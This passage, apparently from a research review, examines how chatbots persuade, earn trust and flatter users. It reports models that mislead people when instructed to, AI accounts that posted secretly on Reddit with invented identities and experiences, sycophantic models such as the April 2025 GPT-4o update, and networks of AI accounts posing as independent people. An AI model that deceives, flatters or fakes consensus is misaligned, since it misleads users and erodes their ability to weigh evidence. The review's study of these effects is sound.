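| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting theories as at refuting them. The standard version's safeguards made little difference, and it almost always followed its instructions. People who heard GPT-4o argue for a theory rated its arguments as stronger, and said they learned more new information, than people who heard it argue against one.

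Arguing for the truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts. They became much less willing to share posts supporting the theory after the model argued against it, while arguing for it had little effect on what they would share. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

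The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two thirds, but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one. The first effect shrank partly because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In many of these, it started to list true facts and ended up arguing against the theory, which made people believe the theory less. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's.

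The AI could still mislead people with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate, arguing for a theory raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 points in the one with the accuracy instruction. So checking claims one at a time won't catch every misleading argument. A list of true facts about government secrecy, for example, can make a false story about a particular government programme seem likely.

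The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 alongside the last three models in the table. It usually argued against the theory, even when told to argue for it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three models complied about nine times out of ten.

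Costello and colleagues also had an AI correct the false claims in a second conversation before participants left. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. The correction came immediately and began with a warning that the first AI had probably misled participants, neither of which normally happens.

### Why might more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data cannot separate. Each claim may add a little evidence, so a listener who hears more of them has better grounds for changing her mind. Or people may differ in what convinces them, so a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to mention something that a particular listener cares about. Finally, listeners may treat the number of claims as a cue, much as Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students did.

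The second explanation is easy to put into numbers. If each claim has a 5% chance of being one that a listener finds decisive (an invented figure), then the chance of making at least one such claim in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. Each further claim adds less than the one before, as in the experiments. But the other explanations also fit this pattern. Later claims tend to overlap with earlier ones, so they add less evidence, and a listener may hardly notice the difference between 30 claims and 40.

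Telling the model about the listener added less than half a point, which suggests that persuasion doesn't depend mainly on finding the right argument for each person, unless models are bad at using such information. Costello and colleagues' experiments give some evidence against the idea that only the number of claims matters. Conversations in each of the first three experiments averaged about 12 or 13 specific, checkable claims, but the model was much less effective at promoting a theory when it was instructed to make only true claims. These averages combine claims for and against the theories, so the number of claims in favour may still have fallen.

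People's failure to notice false claims is weak evidence that they are counting claims rather than weighing evidence. People who count claims will not care whether the claims are true, but people who weigh evidence carefully will also be misled by a false claim if they have no reason to doubt it.

Removing facts from an AI's arguments shows that they matter, but not why, because it removes evidence, possible points of agreement and the impression of a long list all at once. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes earlier work in which AI conversations stopped reducing belief in conspiracy theories when the model had to persuade without counter-evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) separates facts from length. Its "No Facts" chatbot wrote 829 words per conversation but made only about 7 claims, while its "Concise" chatbot wrote 588 words and made about 18. Comparing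 the two can show whether facts matter more than words.

A better test would fix the claims in advance and assign them at random, keeping word count and reply speed the same. Other people would first rate how strong each claim was. One group of participants would then hear 5 different claims and another would hear 20. A third group would hear 20 claims that only restated the same 5 reasons. Each person in a fourth group would hear only the claim likely to convince them most, judging by their earlier answers.

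| Comparison | If claims add evidence | If one claim has to hit home | If number is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 different claims rather than 5 | Larger effect | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| 20 claims restating 5 reasons, rather than 5 claims | Little gain | Little gain | About the same gain as from 20 different claims |
| 20 weak claims rather than 5 weak ones | Small gain | Small gain | About the same gain as with strong claims |
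| One well-chosen claim rather than 20 different ones | Much smaller effect | Nearly the same effect | Much smaller effect |

The experiment should also vary how much the issue matters to participants, because more than one explanation may be right. In the 1984 study, people with little at stake responded to the number of arguments, while people with more at stake responded to the quality of the arguments.

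The result would help predict how much an accuracy requirement can achieve. If claims persuade people because of the evidence they provide, forcing a model to be truthful should weaken bad cases most, because fewer good facts support them. If people mostly respond to the number of claims, a model could keep much of its influence by listing true but barely relevant facts.

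## When do people defer to a chatbot as an authority?

People who can't judge the reasons for a claim can instead consider who is making it. In medicine, law and engineering, most people find someone qualified and take that person's word. They can do this without knowing the subject as long as they can tell who is qualified, but a chatbot can imitate many of the usual signs.

### Why deferring to experts is usually sound

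Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments. On her own she would pick the better one 60% of the time, while her doctor would pick it 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). If their mistakes are unrelated, only the doctor is right in 36% of cases and only the patient is right in 6%. The doctor is therefore right in six out of seven disagreements, and she does best to accept his choice every time. If her adviser only seems to be a doctor and actually picks at random, deferring to him reduces her accuracy from 60% to 50%.

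Deferring to an adviser, whether a person or a chatbot, is worthwhile whenever the adviser is more accurate than the person asking, even if the adviser is often wrong. People who accept a chatbot's answer on a subject they know nothing about may therefore be acting sensibly, and a high level of trust is not in itself a mistake. Trust becomes a problem when the answers get worse but the signs of expertise stay the same.

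Signs of authority include a title, a respected institution, technical vocabulary, a confident tone and references to research. Some are hard for a person to fake. A medical title takes years to earn, and many countries punish people who claim one falsely. Someone who has only memorised technical terms may struggle with a follow-up question. A language model can produce the vocabulary, the tone and the references in every reply.

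*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) contrasts trust in chatbots with trust in industrial machinery, whose operators learn its limits through training and by watching it work. The paper argues that people trust chatbots because of features such as fluency and apparent knowledge, and suggests thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson for the company that runs it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the experiments only partly support it.

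### Obedience and expertise

The most famous experiments on authority measured obedience, which is different from believing an expert. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants at Yale University to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was acting. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

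Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiment in 2009. For ethical reasons he stopped at 150 volts, when the man first demands to be let out. He found that 70% of participants were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of Milgram's experiment. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have since argued that Milgram's participants cooperated because they believed in the study's scientific purpose, not out of blind obedience, and that they tended to refuse when the experimenter gave them a direct order. If this is right, people defer more to a chatbot that seems to speak for science or medicine than to one that sounds commanding.

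### Do people think machines are more objective?

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar gave the name "machine heuristic" to the assumption that something is accurate and unbiased because a machine produced it. The assumption is reliable for pocket calculators but less so for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote and their operators can instruct them to take a side.

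People sometimes reject advice from algorithms and sometimes prefer it. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Psychologists call these responses "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation". The findings are compatible because the aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm fail. Users often can't see a chatbot's mistakes, so they may never develop that aversion.

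People now seem to trust the same information slightly less when it is labeled as AI-generated. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults identical information labeled as either AI-generated or traditional search results. Participants said they trusted the AI version less and were less willing to share it. The trust result is less certain than the other main results because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed in a further check.

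In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) told 1,502 American adults that health advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the advice most credible when they thought it came from the human. But they gave about as much weight, and sometimes more, to whether the advice matched common sense. For example, they were sceptical of advice to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux, although it was correct for the patient described. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to identify the source, so the label may matter less to ordinary readers, who don't always notice it.

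The study found little evidence that people expect machines to be neutral. Giving advice about egg freezing a liberal or conservative slant affected how biased people thought it was, but the researchers detected no difference in this effect between human and AI sources. However, people who distrusted medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other participants did. They may be drawn to a machine partly because it isn't a doctor.

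People who prefer human experts may still follow a chatbot's advice once they are talking to it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so the difference probably reflects how well the AI argued more than any belief in its objectivity.

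### Citations that few readers check

A citation is useful partly because readers can look it up. Those who don't may still assume that nobody would cite a source that doesn't support the claim.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five, shown as small numbers after the text. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers swapped in web addresses from other people's questions. The average rating was 7.7 with no citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five.

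Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Random citations raised trust by about 0.1 points, which is small enough to be chance, while valid ones raised it by about 0.4. It is also unclear why valid citations raised trust more, since readers could see a citation's address only by moving the mouse over its number, and they did this for only about 10% of the answers with citations. The gap may partly reflect chance differences between the groups, because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as coming from ten different people.

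The researchers counted moving the mouse over a citation as checking it, whether or not the reader opened the page. People put less trust in the answers they checked than in the others. This doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, because they may have checked the answers they already doubted. When people checked an answer with random citations, they trusted it about as much as an answer with no citations. Finding an irrelevant web address did not make them trust the chatbot's later answers less.

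Li and Aral's much larger experiment gives better evidence that irrelevant citations increase trust. Links made people trust AI search results more, and the increase was about the same for valid links as for broken or invented ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. Citations can still help readers who use them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, real sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

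In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers, one better supported than the other, and asked which they trusted more. Participants then saw the same pairs with notes on each answer's quality, such as a list of supporting passages or a statement that the answer had "no traceable origin". They chose the better-supported answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them.

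Participants often commented that sources had settled factual questions for them, but they dismissed sources on matters of opinion. One wrote that "sources are not needed for subjective questions". This is sensible for a question like which superhero film is best, but less so for whether a policy is fair, since arguments about policy usually rest on facts. The study had only 21 participants, and the difference between types of question comes from their comments rather than a direct test.

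### Sounding certain

How confident a chatbot's answer sounds can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an AI's answer when different phrases introduced it.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
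| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied more on answers phrased as "I would answer it's" than on those phrased as "I'm pretty sure it's", although only the second phrase expresses any confidence. They may have taken the plain answer as confident and "pretty sure" as an admission of doubt. A chatbot that doesn't mention its uncertainty may therefore seem more certain than one that says it is fairly confident.

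Trusting a confident tone is a good rule if the speaker sounds sure only when he is likely to be right. To test whether a language model's tone could be made useful in this way, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of its explanations to match the probability that the model internally assigned to its answer. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The method is only as good as the model's internal estimates, and it works only if the developer wants the model to admit doubt.

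A developer may have a commercial reason not to show uncertainty. Li and Aral coloured some text to show how confident the AI was. The colours reduced trust even when they marked both high and low confidence, and reduced it further when they marked only low confidence. A search company that is honest about uncertainty could therefore seem less trustworthy than a competitor that hides it.

### Trusting wrong medical answers

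Medical advice is a hard test because patients often can't check it and mistakes can be serious. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four doctors judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. Other people then rated a selection of replies without knowing who had written them.

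| Reply | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |

People trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' replies. But an answer could be labelled "low accuracy" if most of the four doctors who rated it answered "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, so some of these answers may have been partly right. The doctors' replies were also a weak standard of comparison, because people found them harder to understand, and the published examples contain spelling mistakes and broken sentences. The study used GPT-3, which is several generations old, so it is a better guide to how people judge medical answers than to how often today's chatbots get them wrong.

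In another part of the study, the researchers told some people that a doctor had written the replies. This made people trust the accurate AI replies more, but it had no detectable effect on their trust in the inaccurate ones. Labels also seemed to influence doctors. Those who knew which replies came from AI rated them as less accurate than the doctors' replies, while the ratings from a different group who didn't know showed no significant difference.

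People were better at spotting bad advice in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a survey of 115 people, mostly Europeans. Each participant saw 15 short chatbot conversations about common health problems such as heartburn and fever. Depending on the conversation, 62% to 87% of participants judged correct advice to be accurate, and 11% to 36% judged wrong advice to be accurate. The wrong advice may have been easier to recognise because a chatbot had been asked to make it wrong, and no doctor checked which advice was right.

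Participants in this survey thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and the tone had little influence on their judgements. These results may differ from those in the table of phrases because "Maybe it's" followed by a single answer gives people little else to judge by, whereas a paragraph about chest pain contains advice they can compare with what they already know. But Denecke and Gabarron did not vary tone and accuracy independently or randomise the order of the conversations, so their survey can't settle the question.

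### When an authoritative manner makes no difference

Sounding like an authority did not help a chatbot raise money. For *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues built eight chatbots that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Each was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The authoritative versions had instructions to say "we" rather than "I", to make statements rather than ask questions, and to avoid words such as "perhaps". After a three-minute conversation, 360 people decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

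An authoritative manner affected neither donations nor trust, although the researchers had expected the authoritative, optimistic and emotional styles to work best. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, yet donated slightly more after talking to them, though this difference was borderline. In general, people who trusted their chatbot more donated more, so something else must have offset this lower trust. It may have been sadness, since people felt considerably worse after talking to the pessimistic chatbots.

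The test of authority was weak. When the researchers asked 193 other people to describe the chatbots' styles, 89% correctly identified optimism or pessimism, but only 59% recognised whether a chatbot was meant to be authoritative or submissive. Fewer than a quarter recognised the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive, possibly because a cheerful chatbot sounds confident even when it hedges.

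An authoritative manner can even make people more careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested several chatbots with community health workers in India. On questions the workers already knew the answers to, a chatbot that sounded like a friendly colleague led them to agree without much thought. One that spoke for the health department slowed them down, and their trust depended more on whether its answers were correct. These workers could check the answers against their own knowledge, which patients usually can't do.

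*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also found that a neutral assistant that made no personal references was the most persuasive. Neither warmth nor personal references detectably changed how much people relied on the assistant. With every version, including the neutral one, 54–60% of people who had first approved a budget recommended by experts went on to reject it.

### An adviser that is always wrong

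If people deferred to a chatbot only because it was usually right, they would stop once it kept making mistakes. Jones and colleagues tested whether people do stop, using two-choice questions, many about physics or probability. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions with a language model. On the first four, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student's original answer.

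On that last question, a model persuaded 95% of students if it had been right every time before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% even if it had been wrong every time. The researchers had picked a question each student was unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The students were about as easy to persuade of false answers as of true ones.

Students who were not told the correct answers did not distinguish good advisers from bad ones. Jones and colleagues report that, across the experiments, people who got this feedback followed accurate advisers 67% of the time and inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed accurate advisers 38% of the time and inaccurate ones 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that a good record gave an adviser no advantage. Most chatbot users probably get little such feedback.

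Students who noticed that the model was often wrong thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead them. The researchers had in fact told it to mislead the students. This difference matters because a user might reasonably keep consulting an adviser that makes honest mistakes on difficult questions, but not one that is deliberately misleading her.

### Invented experience on Reddit

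Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best, and an account posted it after a random delay. Some replies used the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts.

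The users had not consented, and many objected to the secrecy, the profiling and the false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the study's leader received a formal warning.

The forum's moderators later released the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify the tactics in 1,532 of these comments, from 33 accounts.

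| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the user | 93.3% |
| Referred to outside sources such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to the user's identity, such as age or politics | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality | 42.9% |
| Relied on an organisation's authority | 6.5% |
| Cited formal credentials | 3.9% |

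The accounts seldom relied on formal credentials, which readers might have questioned or asked them to prove, and appealed far more often to personal experience. On an anonymous forum, nobody can easily check whether someone has worked with construction workers or survived an assault, and asking for proof may seem rude. Human users can lie about such things too, but a person who describes an experience has usually had it. The AI accounts had no lives to describe, so all their claims of personal experience were false.

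Jaidka and Ahmed say that human commenters on the forum behave differently from the AI accounts. According to earlier studies, most human counter-arguments make no appeal to authority, and those that do rely mainly on experience rather than outside sources. This comparison is rough because it uses other studies' samples of comments instead of human replies from the same discussions. Comparing AI and human replies within each discussion would show more clearly what was unusual about the AI accounts.

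The classification also can't show which tactics changed people's minds. The accounts persuaded some users, with publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account, but the analysis didn't compare successful comments with unsuccessful ones. Nor does the archive record which model wrote each comment or whether the comment was personalised. Users may have responded to the false biographies or just to the arguments.

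## What happens when a chatbot agrees with its user, or many bots agree with one another?

The AI accounts on Change My View disagreed with almost everyone, but most chatbots tend to agree with their users. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. People tend to trust those who like them and think as they do, which makes them more likely to trust a sycophantic chatbot. They also tend to follow the majority, so anyone who controls many bots has a reason to make them agree. In both cases, people treat agreement as evidence, but it is evidence only if those who agree might have disagreed.

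### What agreement is worth

A friend who wishes a person well has little reason to mislead her, and one who shares her tastes is a good guide to which films she'll enjoy. A friend's agreement can also tell her something about facts. Suppose she and her friend each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, independently of each other. They are both right in 36% of cases and both wrong in 16%, so when they agree, they are right about 69% of the time. If the friend always agrees just to be nice, his agreement gives her no information, and she is still right 60% of the time.

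Most flatterers are somewhere in between. The adviser in the middle row of the table agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong.

| Adviser | Chance she is right if he agrees | Chance she is right if he disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 69% | 50% |
| Usually agrees | 63% | 43% |
| Always agrees | 60% | (never happens) |

Someone who knows her adviser is a flatterer can still learn from him, mainly from his objections. His agreement misleads her if she gives it the weight she would give a friend's.

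### Why training rewards agreement

Training a chatbot on ratings of its answers makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Some ratings can come from users, who may prefer replies that agree with them. Suppose users are wrong on 30% of the questions where they state an opinion, and give a thumbs-up to 90% of replies that agree with them and 60% of replies that don't. A chatbot that always agrees gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time, although it is wrong on 30% of these questions. One that is always right gets a thumbs-up 81% of the time. Training on these ratings alone would favour the first chatbot, even if nobody had decided to flatter users.

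In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal and made several other changes. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

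OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and none of the tests run before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good ratings. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday night the company was changing the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release. This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation an early assessment, so it is better evidence that user ratings can miss sycophancy than that they caused it.

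### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from 2025 or earlier with people who had answered the same requests for advice. According to the paper's summary, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, though the figure appears to be in percentage points. On general questions, the human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so about 87% of the time on average, which is 48 points higher.

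These rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such replies to about 900 of the 3,000 general questions, so most replies took no explicit side. The researchers report that other ways of counting also showed models endorsing users more than people do.

They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top reply to every post said that the poster was. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human figure was 0% because the researchers chose only posts with this verdict. The models also had to choose between two verdicts, so one that guessed at random would have sided with the poster about half the time. The result shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but it is weaker evidence that they were flattering the posters.

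Three experiments then tested how agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they told one version of this chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table gives the difference the agreeing version made on a scale from 1 to 7.

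| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair meant being ready to apologise, improve the situation or change one's own behaviour. In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one. This may be partly because the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

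People rated the agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the agreeing chatbot somewhat more and were more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, agreement had a larger effect on people who considered their adviser objective, whether they thought it was a person or a machine. They trusted the reply less when they thought a machine had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

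The main weakness is that the experiments had no comparison group that got neutral advice or no advice. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval. But without such a group, we can't tell how much of the difference came from some people feeling vindicated and how much from others being told they had behaved badly. In the live chats, some of the people who were criticised may have been in the right, so it isn't clear that they should have apologised.

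### When a flattering adviser still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found almost the opposite in an experiment that included people who got no advice. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chat's opening message mentioned their leaning.

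The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the person already wanted to do. Even so, the gap between the final choices of people who began with opposite leanings shrank by about a fifth. It should have grown if people had simply absorbed what the chatbot said, and 82% of 249 surveyed researchers had predicted that it would. On questions with a correct answer, people who talked to the chatbot also made smaller errors.

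This is probably because 38% of the considerations still pointed the other way, and people may not have thought of these themselves. Participants may also have discounted the flattery, as buyers do with advertisements. A second chatbot was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. With this chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no advice. People who used it felt more certain than those who used the ordinary one, although it seems to have reduced their errors by less.

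The two papers agree that a more sycophantic chatbot leaves people's views closer to where they started. They differ on whether an ordinary chatbot does harm compared with none, which only Conlon and Schwardmann could measure. Their tasks, however, gave people little to defend, since few would feel as ashamed of a poor investment decision in an experiment as of being wrong in a quarrel with a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann mention a study of four divisive political issues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes, while openly sycophantic ones sometimes did. The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment on real quarrels and have some participants reflect on theirs without a chatbot.

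### Are newer models more sycophantic?

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. But sycophancy did not clearly increase among models released since 2024, and about two thirds of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

Participants also rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This fits with the higher ratings for agreement in the quarrel experiments if people dislike criticism but don't want constant praise. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an "objective" chatbot averaged 3.66 for respect, while a strongly sycophantic one averaged 4.47. The ordinary chatbot's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones, so developers may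 already be close to the amount of agreement that users like best. People became more confident in their opinions by about the same amount whichever chatbot they talked to.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research that found people were unlikely to recognise sycophancy. Warning users about it doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a warning banner that stayed on the screen throughout the conversation changed what people thought of the chatbot and made them less dependent on it, but didn't reduce its influence on them.

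### Training a model to be warm

People take warmth as a sign that someone likes them, and developers often want chatbots to be warm. A chatbot can show warmth as easily as it can do a favour. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training models to be warm makes them less accurate. They took real conversations with chatbots, had a model rewrite the replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

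The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9 points). The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The increase also depended on what else the user had written.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
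|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right. A kind person might do the same to avoid upsetting a friend, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learned the pattern from human writing, where warmth and reluctance to contradict often go together.

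The researchers ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models in the same way on cold, blunt replies, and those models' accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. The warm models still did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, which got worse at general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in accuracy. But the warm style included "validating language" along with sympathy and informality, so the training may have taught the models to agree as well as to be kind. A developer who kept the sympathy but removed the validation might lose less accuracy.

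### A friendly tone by itself

A warm chatbot would do more damage if its warmth also made people more likely to take its advice. Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, found no clear sign that it does. The 108 participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to judge four moral dilemmas, such as how strongly a junior accountant should lean towards reporting her boss. A chatbot then recommended an answer roughly 15 to 20 points away from theirs. One version expressed care, another used "we" as if facing the problem alongside the participant, and a third was neutral.

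On average, people moved 26% of the way towards the warm chatbot's answer, 14% towards the one that said "we" and 19% towards the neutral one. These differences could easily be due to chance. With about 35 people per version, the study could have detected only a large effect. Participants also didn't find the warm chatbot any warmer than the neutral one, so the study was a weak test of warmth. People who had been unsure of their first answer followed the warm chatbot more than the neutral one, but Oleksa found this while exploring the data and treats it as an idea for further research.

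The larger quarrel experiments support this, because a friendly tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. The reply's comments on their behaviour had a much larger effect. Oleksa's pilot test suggests that a friendly manner can backfire if the chatbot never gives way. In about 27% of the judgements, people moved away from the chatbot's advice, and one participant complained that it tried to seem agreeable while making him do all the compromising.

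### Why a majority is often right

Following the majority works for the same reason as listening to an independent friend, but the benefit grows with the number of advisers. If each of 11 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least six are right is

C(11,6) × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵ + C(11,7) × 0.6⁷ × 0.4⁴ + … + 0.6¹¹ ≈ 75%

where C(11,6) is the number of ways to choose 6 people from 11. The mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. It also works in reverse, since a majority of people who are each right less than half the time is worse than one of them.

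| Advisers | Chance the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 independent | 65% |
| 11 independent | 75% |
| 101 independent | 98% |
| 11 copies of one | 60% |

Eleven copies of an adviser who is right 60% of the time have a majority that is also right 60% of the time, because they all make the same mistakes. Six copies among the 11 are enough to bring the majority back to 60%, since those six decide every vote. Copies meant to mislead do more harm: if four accounts that always give the wrong answer join the 11 independent people, the majority's accuracy falls from 75% to 30%, because at least eight of the 11 must then be right to outvote everyone else.

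Someone who sees 15 answers can't tell which case she is in. Asking several chatbots doesn't reliably solve this, because they learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes. If she tells each one her opinion, the cross-company comparison suggests they will all tend to lean towards it. Agreement from three chatbots is then much weaker evidence than agreement from three independent friends.

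### Do people follow a group of machines?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after actors posing as participants had given an obviously wrong answer. People went along with the error about 4% of the time with one actor, 14% with two, and 32% with three. Adding more actors made little difference. Asch's participants could see the right answer, so many were probably avoiding embarrassment rather than treating the group's answer as evidence.

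Early experiments with robots gave mixed results. In 2018, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated Asch's task with three small robots and found that children often followed them but adults didn't. The same year, Nicole Salomons and colleagues used a guessing game with no objectively correct answers. Adults who saw that three robots agreed on a different answer switched to it 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who didn't see the robots' answers. Many stopped following them after the robots made a bad choice. People seem more likely to follow machines when they can't judge the answer themselves.

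Tianqi Song and colleagues tested chatbots more directly in 2024. Participants discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several, and the researchers kept the content the same. Those who talked to several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. The extra agents added no arguments, so the number of apparent speakers must have made the difference. Participants knew they were talking to machines in a study. Someone who took the agents for separate people would have better reason to count their agreement as evidence.

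### Faking a crowd

Someone who wants to mislead people could run many accounts that pose as unrelated people. Posting the same text often exposed older networks of fake accounts. A language model can give each account its own wording, personality and history, so that many people seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

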